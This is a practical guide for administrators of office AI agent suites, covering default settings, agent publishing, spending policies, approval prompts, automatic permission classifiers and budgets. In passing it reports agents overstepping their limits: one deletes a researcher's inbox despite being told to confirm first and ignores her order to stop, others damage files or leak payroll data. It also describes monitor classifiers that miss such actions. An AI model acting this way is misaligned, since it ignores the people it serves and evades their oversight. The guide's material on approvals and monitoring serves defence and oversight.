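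The setting was still off by default on 28 August, according to futurework.blog's *Copilot Cowork browser use* (2026). Its author gave Cowork a specification for a new agent and told it to build the agent by clicking through Agent Builder. Cowork succeeded, for less than 1,000 credits, or $10. Other attempts failed, once because Cowork couldn't find the right data source. The author didn't recommend building agents this way, but the test showed that an agent can use a browser to reach tools for which the company never approved a connector. Microsoft has announced general availability of the feature, and an administrator should recheck the setting whenever a feature leaves preview.

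Anthropic chose the opposite default for Claude's built-in browser, on both Team and Enterprise plans. The browser starts without the employee's logins, but employees can import cookies from their usual browser so sites open already signed in, and Anthropic leaves that import on too (November 2026). Claude asks permission before acting on a new site, and a blocklist covers high-risk ones. If an administrator later turns the import off, cookies already imported remain until they expire or the employee clears them, so the import is one of the few settings an administrator has to decide on before launch.

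Browser use is most valuable for systems that have a web page but no connector, such as a supplier's portal or an old internal tool. Anthropic lets companies list the permitted sites, so an administrator can allow these systems without opening the rest of the web. The list applies to both the built-in browser and the Chrome extension.

### Building and publishing

An employee who builds an agent for private use, with their own logins, creates little new risk, because the agent can reach only what that employee can. Publishing the agent creates more risk, because colleagues who didn't see how the builder made it start to rely on it, and if it uses a shared connection, they may also gain access through it. OpenAI recommends a service account, a login that belongs to no particular person, for such connections.

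People can gain permission to edit an agent without anyone intending it. In November 2026, the owner of a workspace agent could share it with a whole group, and group members with editing rights could publish new versions. Because access depends on group membership, someone whom IT adds to the support group for an unrelated reason may be able to change the agent that answers the support team's customers.

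Companies have fewer choices with Cowork's projects, which are workspaces with their own files, instructions and memory. As of November 2026, owners could not stop employees from creating them. Microsoft has several tools for making agents, and an administrator should look up the publishing rule in each. *Copilot Spending Policies* (Heil, 2026), a checklist by a consultant on Microsoft products, also advises deciding who pays for what colleagues publish. Heil repeats one user's unverified report that apps shared from Copilot's Code feature use credits even when no AI runs. If so, a forgotten app could cost money every month.

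Restricting publication to a few people can create a queue of requests. Two publishers who answer within a couple of days are better than a committee that meets monthly, because colleagues who have to wait will share their agents by link or describe them in a chat message instead.

### Services that the vendor adds later

Microsoft controls paid agent services through spending policies, which set who may spend credits, on which services and up to what amount. Microsoft's *Managing AI experiences enabled by usage-based billing* describes the screens as they were in June 2026.

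To create the first policy, an administrator with a billing role selects "Get Started". In the side panel that opens, the administrator chooses which subscription to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, will be billed. The administrator then sets a monthly limit for the policy or leaves it unlimited, can add a monthly limit per person, and chooses who receives an email when spending reaches a threshold. The panel has no field for choosing which people or services the policy covers, and the policy covers every user in the organisation unless the administrator selects "Customize setup configuration" before "Activate".

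For later policies, the administrator goes through a series of pages. The default is again "All users", but the administrator can choose one or more security groups instead. Another page lists the services, with a checkbox for each and a toggle called "Allow new services and agents as they become available", which is on by default.

In June the toggle made little difference, because the system covered only two services, Copilot Cowork and the Work IQ API, which is an interface to the engine that gives Copilot its context from company data. By 27 November there were 14 services in one organisation's settings, according to *Protect your wallet* (Niiranen, 2026). A policy that covered both services in June, with the toggle left on, could by then have admitted 12 more without any administrator choosing them.

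Heil's list from November gives some idea of what they were. It includes GitHub Copilot Harness, which is part of Microsoft's agent-building product Copilot Studio, and long-running agent features in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. For companies in the early-access programme, it also includes Autopilot, Microsoft's persistent agent. Such a company could therefore have approved billing for Autopilot when it meant to pay only for Cowork. In September, Asböck, a systems engineer who writes about Microsoft licensing, still called the toggle a new setting, so administrators with older policies should check what theirs contain.

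Leaving the toggle on is reasonable in that employees get new services on the day they arrive, and the policy's credit limits ensure that a disappointing service wastes only money the company has already agreed to spend. But those limits don't protect data or prevent mistakes, and an agent that uses fifty cents' worth of credits can still email the wrong client. Niiranen asks who would be "reckless enough" to leave the toggle on, which is harsh, though the count of 14 services supports the criticism. Niiranen also found that Microsoft's documentation did not fully match the settings, so a reviewer should work from the settings page.

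Microsoft therefore turned browser use off by default and turned the admission of future services on. Perhaps it treated the browser as a security matter and new services as a billing matter. For the company that has to oversee the agents, both are decisions about what an agent may do.

Some defaults take effect only when the vendor makes another change. In November 2026, Cowork had a setting that started new tasks in a mode that approves actions automatically. The setting was already on, but for ordinary tasks on Team plans it would take effect only as Anthropic made that mode their default. An administrator who saw no immediate difference could easily leave it on.

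### The dispute over billing by default

In September 2026 Microsoft announced that it would automatically create spending policies for small businesses. According to a customer message of 21 September, reproduced in DeltaPulse's *Simplifying AI access* (2026), the change would apply to new purchases of Copilot Business, a plan for firms with up to 300 seats. It would start on 19 October for purchases made directly from Microsoft and on 2 November for those made through resellers. The automatic policy would also cover "future eligible services".

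Administrators normally had to enable usage-based billing, create at least one policy and connect it to an Azure subscription themselves. Asböck (2026) reported in *New Microsoft 365 Copilot Business subscriptions from CSP Partners* that Microsoft would now do this for customers with these new subscriptions. Because enabling billing turns on Copilot Cowork, the agent would in practice be on from the start for these customers, although it was off by default when it shipped in June.

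Microsoft's reason was convenience. Nicole Dezen, its chief partner officer, told partners that the change would reduce "billing friction" and let them concentrate on "expanding customer consumption over time", as Millward reported. Customers did face this friction. In June, CIAOPS's *Copilot Cowork Just Hit GA* (2026) described how set-up depended on which Azure subscription could pay, and how customers managed by a reseller got stuck at that point. But Microsoft could have removed that obstacle by preparing the Azure subscription and leaving the customer to activate the spending policy, which is the only step that commits anyone to spending money.

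Microsoft then postponed the date for resellers twice. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1*, reported on 2 October that the change would start on 1 December, a month later than planned, with a default limit of 4,000 credits, or about $40, per user per month. In early November Microsoft postponed it again, to between January and March 2027, and promised resellers at least 30 days to test it first. Microsoft said it had heard their feedback but did not describe it.

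Resellers who spoke to the trade press were fairly relaxed. John Snyder, who runs a reseller in North Carolina, told CRN that the change was "unlikely to be a big deal" because affected clients already paid for Azure by consumption. Another called Cowork a new source of revenue. The objections probably came from the terms. Heil notes that usage charges arrive on the reseller's invoice and that the reseller is financially responsible for them, so it could have to pay for agent work that its customer never knowingly approved. In October a reseller also had to turn the billing off one customer at a time or write software to do it. *Jay McBain on How Microsoft's AI Billing Passes Risk and Liability*, a Business of Tech podcast episode from before the dispute, raised the wider worry that metered AI billing shifts risk to companies that manage technology for others.

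The delays apply only to purchases through resellers. For firms that buy directly, the new default has applied since 19 October, according to Heil, and the automatic policy also covers the Copilot Business licences they already had. Opting out may be awkward. Microsoft told resellers that a limit of zero turns the billing off, but Heil cites an administrator who found that the settings page rejected zero and required at least 2,000 credits per user. A purchase does not replace an existing spending policy, so it is safest to create one before buying.

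### How often people keep defaults

Studies of other choices suggest that many of these settings will stay as the vendor shipped them. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan. Of the employees hired under the new rule, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired the year before, who had to sign up themselves. Many of the automatically enrolled employees also kept the contribution rate and fund the company had picked, a combination few earlier employees had chosen.

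*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, a large effect for such a small change. Results varied widely, and in some studies the default made no difference.

Both works are about individuals making choices for themselves. Administrators may change defaults more often, because looking after settings is part of their job and they have to explain the bill. But where an office manager looks after the software only on Friday afternoons, the retirement plan is probably a good comparison, because keeping a default takes no effort and people often take it for a recommendation.

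### When closed settings drive people elsewhere

Closing every default may send employees to agents outside the suite, even though it would seem the safe choice if defaults persist. Nicole Herskowitz, a Microsoft vice president, made a related argument about price. She argued that charging for each everyday task could lead companies to limit use, so that "only some people get to use AI", as Millward reported. Microsoft benefits from wide use, however, and it is uncertain how often restrictions push people to unapproved tools.

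Switching to another tool is easy. ChatGPT lets people stay signed in to a work account and a personal one and switch between them. Enterprise owners can block this (December 2026). They can also ask OpenAI to stop people from using a company email address to connect supported apps to outside ChatGPT accounts. An employee who opens a private ChatGPT account at work then can't link it to the company mailbox, although existing connections keep working. With such a barrier in place, a company can choose stricter settings with less risk of pushing employees to private accounts. OpenAI offers the second restriction only to Enterprise customers, so smaller firms can't get it.

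The risk that employees will install a rival product also differs between settings. If they have no agent at all, they will notice within a day, and some will find one themselves. Hardly anyone will do so because the company has turned off cookie import or the automatic admission of future services, since nobody relies on these yet. Administrators can therefore turn off settings that nobody depends on with little risk, but should be more generous with basic access.

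If employees who can't yet use Copilot Cowork can see it and request access, the list of requests shows how many want it and in which departments. Leaving a request unanswered for three weeks is probably worse than having no request button, because the employee now knows what the tool does and has been told to wait.

### A starting configuration for a 100-person firm

The firm in this example uses one suite on a small-business plan. It has no security department and gives one person half a day a week to look after the suite. The numbers are judgements, and a firm with regulated data should start with less.

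| Setting | Starting value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | On for 15 people, with at least one from each department; others can request it | The administrator can still read a useful share of the records, and each department finds out what the agent is good for |
| Models | The vendor's automatic choice, with none turned off | The firm doesn't yet know which tasks need an expensive model, and the budget limits the cost in the meantime |
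| Connectors | Calendar, email, main file store and customer database; company accounts only | These are enough for work such as the client review, and private accounts would mix in data the firm has no right to manage |
| Write access | Email and calendar, with a person's approval; read only everywhere else | The recipient often notices a wrong email, while a wrong edit to a customer record may go unnoticed for months |
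| Browser | Off, including cookie import | A browser could let agents write in systems where their connectors only read |
| Building | Anyone in the group, for their own use | The agent works with the builder's own permissions, and people learn quickly by building |
| Publishing | Two named people, who answer within two working days; shared connections only through service accounts | Someone other than the builder looks at each agent before colleagues rely on it |
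| New services, apps and actions | Not admitted automatically; the administrator reviews them on the first Monday of each month | A monthly look takes less time than finding out afterwards what an agent has been able to do |
| Spending policy | The firm's own, for the group of 15, created before it buys Copilot licences | The purchase then leaves the firm's policy in place |

Some suites don't offer all of these settings on a small plan. With Claude Team, the firm would buy 15 seats because it can't switch Cowork on for a group. In ChatGPT Business, an administrator turns apps on or off for the whole workspace. If a suite has no setting for a value in the table, the firm can often enforce that value in the connected application, for example by giving the agent a read-only database login.

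After a month, the firm should first add users to the group, because more users under the same limits add more experience than risk. It can then allow the browser on a few named sites if a task requires it. Write access to the customer database should come last, and only after someone has compared a few dozen of the agent's proposed edits with what an employee would have entered.

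## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Requiring a person's approval before an agent sends email protects a firm only if that person notices when something is wrong. People often miss problems, especially after many similar requests, so a firm has to choose which actions an employee should review and decide how to handle the rest.

### What happens during an approval

Suppose the agent has finished Thursday's client review and proposes a call to the email tool, specifying the recipient, subject, text and attachment. The runtime pauses the call until the account manager has seen the proposed action and allowed or denied it. If the manager allows it, the runtime executes the call. Otherwise, the runtime returns the refusal to the model as the result of the call, and the agent may propose something else, such as saving the email as a draft. The runtime also records the manager's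 decision.

The parameters matter more than the action's name, because "send email" looks the same whether the review is going to the client or to a company with a similar name. An approval should cover only the parameters shown on the screen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one that runs, and recommends a new check whenever the parameters change after review.

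Many prompts let an employee approve more than a single action. When Claude works in the Chrome browser, the employee can choose "Allow all for this website", according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. In Cowork, employees approve a connector's write tools for each task (November 2026), so an administrator should test whether approving one email also lets the agent send the next.

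Telling the agent in the prompt to ask first is much weaker than having the runtime hold a call until a person approves it, because a model can ignore an instruction but can't execute a held call. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

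### A rule for sorting actions

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate in which the runtime first blocks actions covered by a deny rule, then lets through those covered by an allow rule, and sends the rest to a person. The rules depend on whether someone can undo the action and how much damage a mistake would do. For office work, it helps to consider separately how far the action reaches outside the organisation and how much value is at stake, because a colleague who gets a wrong message will usually ignore it if asked, but a client may not.

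That gives a workable rule:

- Block an action if nobody can undo it and a mistake could cost a serious sum or destroy work. The agent may prepare it, but a person completes it in the other system.
- Allow an action if the employee can undo it alone, it stays inside the organisation and a mistake would cost a few minutes.
- Ask about everything else.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Does it reach outsiders? | What is at stake | Rule |
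|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the employee's calendar | Nothing to undo | No | Very little | Allow |
| Save a draft in the employee's own folder | Yes | No | Very little | Allow |
| Move an internal meeting | Yes, though colleagues get a notice | No | A few people's time | Ask for the first month, then allow |
| Edit a customer record | Yes, if someone notices | No | Errors that spread into later work | Ask, showing the old and new values |
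| Email the review to the client | No | Yes | The client's trust, perhaps confidential data | Ask every time |
| Share a folder with an outside address | Only in part, since copies remain | Yes | Everything in the folder, including later additions | Ask, listing what is in it |
| Delete files permanently | No | No | Possibly years of work | Block; the agent can move them to the bin |
| Pay an invoice | Rarely | Yes | The amount of the invoice | Block; the agent prepares the payment and a person releases it |

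These lines are judgements, and a firm may well draw them elsewhere. They resemble what users say they want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners, who cared whether an action matched what they had asked for and whether they could undo it. Anthropic is stricter about the last two rows than most firms would be. Its Chrome guide lists purchases and permanent deletion among the actions Claude may not take in any permission mode.

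The same tool can fall under different rules depending on how it is used. An email to one client needs only a quick check, but a second person should probably approve the same email if it goes to 4,000 customers. Very fine distinctions add work, though, because someone has to update the rules each time a connector gains a tool.

Applying the rule to one action at a time can also miss violations that develop over several steps. Suppose a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a report and, several steps later, requests approval to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request looks wrong. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. An approver can catch it only if the approval prompt also shows where the file's contents came from and what the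 user originally ruled out.

### OpenAI's two levels of control

For workspace agents, OpenAI divides these decisions between administrators and builders. Administrators choose which apps and actions are available and can limit the parameters that an action accepts across the workspace, according to OpenAI's security overview from April 2026. For example, they could prevent every agent from sending email outside the company's domain. Builders then set the approval rule for each agent.

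As of November 2026, write actions are set to "Always ask" by default. The alternatives are "Never ask" and, in some apps, a custom setting that treats each write action separately. The custom setting is usually the better choice. For example, it can let an agent that handles support tickets add internal notes freely but require it to ask before replying to a customer.

ChatGPT's approval settings for ordinary chats look similar to those for workspace agents, and an administrator could easily confuse the two. As of December 2026, an app in a chat can be set to ask about everything, ask only before making changes, approve low-risk actions automatically or, for some apps, never ask. OpenAI states that these permissions don't govern workspace agents, which follow their builder's settings. An agent may therefore send email without asking anyone, even if an administrator has set the email app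 to "Always ask" for chats. Administrators can use OpenAI's Compliance API, which exposes the full configuration of every agent, to look for write actions set to "Never ask".

### Scheduled runs and chat channels

An approval step needs someone available to respond. If a scheduled agent reaches an "Always ask" action when nobody is there, it has to wait, fail or continue without that action, and the builder should find out which before relying on it. Switching the action to "Never ask" avoids the interruption but removes the check from runs that nobody is watching.

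It is safer to have the overnight run read, calculate and draft, and have a person send the result in the morning. The approval prompt should show when the agent gathered its data, because a client may have replied since then.

If an approval request appears in a chat channel with sixty people, each may assume that someone else will read it, and the first to click may know the least about the matter. The builder should therefore name one approver. Channel instructions can tell an OpenAI agent whom to ask, but the runtime does not enforce them, so the agent may not follow them.

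Agents in a channel also generally use a shared connection, with one login for everyone's requests. Suppose a finance manager builds an agent to answer questions about supplier invoices, connects it to the company's file store with a personal login, and adds it to a Slack channel. That login can open the payroll folder as well as the invoice folder.

A sales representative in the channel asks what the company pays its contractors in Leeds. The agent searches the file store, and the closest match is a payroll spreadsheet with individual names. The request carries the finance manager's login, so the file store returns the file. The agent then posts a summary that everyone in the channel can read. If the sales representative had tried to open the spreadsheet directly, the file store would have denied access.

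Nobody in this example acted maliciously, and an approval rule for write actions would not have stopped it, because the agent only read a file and answered a question. The file store's log lists the finance manager as the person who opened the spreadsheet. An agent's memory in Slack belongs to the channel (April 2026), so a colleague who joins next month might get the same figures.

The service account that OpenAI recommends prevents this only if its access is limited to what the agent needs. In the example, that means a login that can open only the invoice folder. A builder can also restrict an agent to reading one document. If the agent doesn't have to be in Slack, the simplest remedy is to run it in ChatGPT and have each person sign in. To test whichever remedy the builder chooses, an ordinary member of the channel should ask the agent about a harmless file that they can't open themselves.

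### Do people read what they approve?

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). An earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93%. Most of the requests were probably harmless and deserved approval, so these rates don't show that users approve without reading.

In a more direct test described in the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding task, and partway through each session one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was using the study to justify replacing these prompts. Part of the decline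 may also be because testers who clicked fastest were more likely to reach 50 prompts. Even so, people protecting their own files could refuse dangerous commands several times as often and still approve many of them.

Office workers may be more attentive when the prompts are few and in plain language. Yan studied 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 94% of the necessary actions but only 40% of the other seven. They were evidently reading the prompts, since 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. They still let it read the user's bank transactions about a third of the time, though the day was fictional and nobody's money was at risk.

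The information in the approval prompt makes a large difference. Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen and gave each volunteer 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
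| The exact parameters as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original restrictions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked in a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last screen may not be better than the full log. After adjustment, the plausible range runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals with the last screen to 4 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a study where half the requests were unsafe. They would probably be less alert in an office, where a bad request might come once a month.

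Approval prompts in agent suites have often given people too little usable information to judge an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found some prompts that asked whether to allow an action without giving any context, and others that showed raw commands, which people without technical training typically can't judge. Poor prompts also lead people to turn prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't measure how often automatic approval leads to damage.

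Reviewing finished work is not a reliable substitute for approving actions beforehand. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a fault. They readily found faults that caused a visible failure, but when the work looked complete and passed the available checks, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. A client review with one wrong figure would also look complete, so a reviewer could miss the error in the same way.

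### Fewer approvals in better places

A careful decision takes about half a minute, judging by the last screen in the table. Twenty a day take an employee 11 minutes, which is tolerable. Two hundred would take nearly two hours, and no one will spend that long, so if a firm asks for approval of every action, employees will click through the requests quickly without considering them carefully.

People seem to engage more when asked how the work should proceed. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan contains choices that the user cares about and can still easily change. The timing of checks also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found in an experiment with 48 people that confirmations during a long task, rather than only at the end, cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. For the client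 review, one check could come when the agent has chosen its sources and another just before it sends the email.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. Over the same period, the share of turns in which they interrupted it rose from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and that requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It also estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible. If that held in offices, a firm could require approval for every irreversible action and rarely interrupt anyone.

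It probably doesn't hold for office agents. About half of those calls came from software engineering, and a Claude model classified the calls. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which office agents send all day. Interrupting an agent also requires somebody to be watching it, and an account manager who has closed the laptop isn't, though a programmer with the agent's output on the screen may be.

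Fewer prompts did not make people more careful in Yan's study either. One group got 10 prompts instead of 18 because a model had approved some harmless actions in advance. This group approved 46% of the actions that went beyond the task, slightly more than the 40% approved by people who saw every prompt. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so fewer prompts might still help over a working week.

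A third group in the study wrote its own standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions referred to them. The groups differed in several ways, so the rules may not have caused this. Still, "ask" only postpones the decision to a busier moment, though it feels cautious when someone fills in a settings page. A firm that already knows the answer should choose "allow" or "never".

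### Automatic screening and its limits

Another way to reduce approval prompts is to have a second model review actions, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without review, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can reverse. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks them. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the same information again and reasons before answering. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to allow an action.

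A blocked agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over. If the run is unattended, it ends.

In Anthropic's first tests, the complete system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In the later study with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through, so having someone who approves requests out of habit check the commands the classifier allowed would have added almost no protection.

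Vendors are already bringing this to office products. In late October 2026, Anthropic began making automatic approval the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Team plan. In November, new Cowork tasks on Enterprise plans still started with manual approval, except in the Chrome side panel. OpenAI has a similar option to approve low-risk actions in chats.

Independent results are much worse. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic checkers of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on tasks such as cleaning up old files. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. The checkers also blocked between 10% and 37% of legitimate actions. Stronger models did not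 reliably help. One seemed to reduce Claude Code's wrongful approvals from 10 in 24 to 1 in 24, but only because it refused to answer, which Claude Code treats as a block.

The two sets of results are compatible because Anthropic's testers saw clearly dangerous commands, while Yang and colleagues used ordinary actions on the wrong target, such as deleting a colleague's files along with the user's own. In 132 of the 143 cases, neither the request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule that the action broke. A human approver with the same information might also have missed these violations, though the study didn't test people. Anthropic had noticed something similar in the 17% its classifier missed, where the classifier usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

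All of these figures come from coding, and Anthropic notes that its August data apply specifically to Claude Code. An office agent's mistakes more often involve the wrong recipient or client, and these resemble the cases that the checkers missed. For work that involves money, messages in the user's name or important files, Anthropic's Chrome guide advises people to stay close or consider manual approval. Screening can therefore reasonably replace prompts about small internal changes, but a person should still approve emails to clients.

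More specific requests help both kinds of approval. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, the checkers' misses on the same actions fell to between 8% and 26%, and wrong blocks fell to 2% or 3%. In 384 new runs with the added sentence, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions. The researchers took those sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so a busy employee will write less exact ones. But typing "update the next-meeting date, only for clients assigned to me" instead of "tidy up the client records" takes a few more seconds and gives the agent, the classifier and the approver the same limit to check against.

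## Setting spending budgets that hold

Approval rules cover what an agent does to the outside world, but most of its steps, such as searching, reading and reasoning, cost money and need no approval. A budget limits that cost. To set one that works, a company has to know roughly what its tasks cost and how quickly the suite stops work once the budget runs out.

### What a task costs

Microsoft charges $0.01 per credit on its pay-as-you-go plan, according to the August 2026 edition of its *Copilot Credits Guide*. The number of credits a Copilot Cowork task uses depends on the model, context, tool calls and running time.

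An employee can't see most of this when typing a request. Suppose two account managers each ask for a review of a different client, using the same words. One client has exchanged a few emails with the firm, so the agent starts with 5,000 tokens of material and finishes in 15 steps. The other has been in a dispute for a year, so the agent starts with 40,000 tokens and needs 30 steps. The runtime resends this starting material, *c*, at each of the *n* steps, which adds *n* × *c* tokens to the earlier formula, *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2. With *k* at 2,000 tokens per step, the first review takes 315,000 tokens and the second 2,130,000, nearly seven times as many. The bills would probably differ by less, because vendors can reuse earlier computation and the other charges don't grow at the same rate.

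The software around the model also affects the price. In June 2026, Microsoft ran 12 work prompts through both Copilot Cowork and Claude Cowork, using Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in each, and calculated that its own product cost 30–40% less per prompt on average. Microsoft designed the test and did the pricing, and there were only 125 runs, so buyers may not see the same saving.

Microsoft sorts Cowork tasks into light, medium and heavy for planning. A light task uses a few sources and produces at most one output, a medium task combines several sources into two or more outputs, and a heavy task gathers material broadly and produces many. NPI (2026), which advises companies on technology purchases, reported the credit ranges in Microsoft's June guide. The client review closely resembles the example given for a medium task, a briefing for a customer meeting drawn from emails, the calendar, the customer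 database and files.

Microsoft changed the ranges a month later. According to Licensing School's *Copilot Credits Guide* (2026), a running account of changes to Microsoft's document, a light task now uses at least 100 credits and a heavy one more than 700. Third parties disagree about where the medium range begins. MaestroLabs' *Microsoft Copilot Credits explained* puts it at 300 credits, and HubSite 365's *Copilot Cowork Pricing* puts it at about 400.

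| Task | Credits, June 2026 | Credits, from July 2026 | Cost at the later figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 70–200 | 100 to about 300 | $1–$3 |
| Medium | 400–600 | 300 or 400 to 700 | $3–$7 |
| Heavy | Over 1,500 | Over 700 | Over $7 |

The June ranges didn't cover tasks that used between 600 and 1,500 credits. Any such task that uses more than 700 now counts as heavy, so the lower threshold doesn't mean that heavy work became cheaper. futurework.blog's *New in Cowork* (2026) describes a real task that used 1,300 credits ($13) on Opus 4.8, which the June ranges would not have covered.

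Microsoft calls these figures rough planning estimates, and they go out of date quickly. Licensing School counted four updates to the guide in September and four more in October. Niiranen found that it had grown from 12 pages to 41 in just over five months. Anyone who puts an estimate in a budget should note which edition it came from.

A company's own measurements are better, though they can also conflict. Cowork's /cost command shows the approximate credits used by the open task, the person's total for the month and what remains. Collab365's *Copilot Cowork shows task credit use before limits bite* notes that the figure is an estimate and not a billing record. *Copilot Cowork just got a price tag* (2026) describes a month in which the blogger was away for two weeks. A third-party tool estimated the month's spending at well into three figures, while the /cost command gave about half as much.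 Only the invoice can settle such a difference, so a company should compare its estimates with its first invoice.

A company setting a budget also needs to know how unevenly people spend. Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* (December 2026) reports that Claude Code costs an average of about $13 per developer per active day across companies, and that 90% of users stay below $30. The remaining tenth cost more than twice the average. Office work has different costs, but spending probably isn't much more even among its users. A limit set near the average would stop the heaviest users early every month.

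### How large the limits should be

For 100 users, Microsoft's default limit of 4,000 credits per person makes a ceiling of 400,000 credits, or $4,000 a month, as Heil calculated.

The default of 4,000 credits is lower than Microsoft's own planning figures suggest. *Copilot Cowork just got a price tag* reports that Microsoft's model assumes 22 to 38 tasks per user per month. A user would need 2,750 to 4,750 credits if every task were light (125 credits), and 11,000 to 19,000 if every task were a typical medium one (500 credits). The default therefore suits someone who gives Cowork mostly light tasks.

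Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of the 100 people use 1,000 credits each, and the other ten each want to run 20 tasks at 550 credits. The 90 need 90,000 credits and the ten need 110,000, so total demand is 200,000 credits, or $2,000. But each of the ten needs 11,000 credits and may use only 4,000, which is enough for seven tasks. Together the ten finish 70 of their 200 tasks, and the firm spends about $1,285, although its $4,000 ceiling would have covered the full $2,000.

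A shared pool solves that problem. Topedia Blog's *New Cost Management policies for Microsoft 365 Copilot finally offer spending limits* says administrators can set either one combined limit for everyone in a policy or a limit for each user. With a single pool of 200,000 credits, all 200 tasks fit and the maximum spend falls to $2,000. But one faulty overnight run could use up the pool, and all 100 people would lose access until the next month.

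Group limits combine a shared budget with a cap for each user. The firm could give the 90 ordinary users a total of 120,000 credits, with at most 2,000 each, and the ten heavy users a total of 130,000, with at most 15,000 each. Even if five of the heavy users reached their caps, the other five could still finish their work.

| Arrangement | Most the firm can spend in a month | Tasks the ten heavy users can finish | Most one person's agents can spend |
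|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 credits per person | $4,000 | 70 of 200 | $40 |
| One pool of 200,000 credits, no personal limits | $2,000 | All 200, unless someone drains the pool | $2,000 |
| Two groups, each with a total and a personal limit | $2,500 | All 200 | $150 |

Groups need updating because people change jobs and light users may become heavy users within months. For 100 people, two or three groups are probably enough.

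When a person belongs to more than one spending policy, Microsoft applies the one with the highest limit per user in full and doesn't add the limits together (Heil, 2026, *Your Copilot budget has a leak. You built it yourself*). If the per-user limits are equal, the policy with the larger overall limit applies. If those are also equal, the newest policy applies.

This makes it easy to give a group a higher limit than everyone else but hard to give it a lower one. If the policy for all users allows 4,000 credits, a separate policy that allows interns 1,000 has no effect. The lowest limit therefore belongs in the policy for all users, with higher limits for particular groups. In an earlier checklist, Heil advised administrators to test the order of policies in their own settings. That is still sensible, particularly to see how Microsoft ranks a policy with no personal limit.

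### Alerts and hard caps

An alert notifies someone that spending has reached a threshold, while a hard cap blocks further use. Vendors call both "budgets" or "limits", so an administrator can easily set an alert thinking it is a cap.

Microsoft's older pay-as-you-go budgets, which apply to Copilot Chat and SharePoint agents, only trigger email alerts. According to Microsoft's instructions, usage can continue after the company exceeds its budget. The email can take up to 24 hours to arrive. If an administrator then turns the service off, people may be able to keep using the agents for another two hours.

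Microsoft introduced spending policies in June 2026 and says that people who reach a limit lose access to the agents and services until the first of the next month. But the administrator can choose "Don't limit monthly spending", and the limit per person is optional, so a company can have a spending policy that has no limit.

By default, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, notifies customers who reach a spending limit but lets the charges continue, according to its *Getting started with budget controls*. To stop the charges, an administrator has to turn on "Stop usage when budget limit is reached" for every limit, both for the whole enterprise and for each cost centre.

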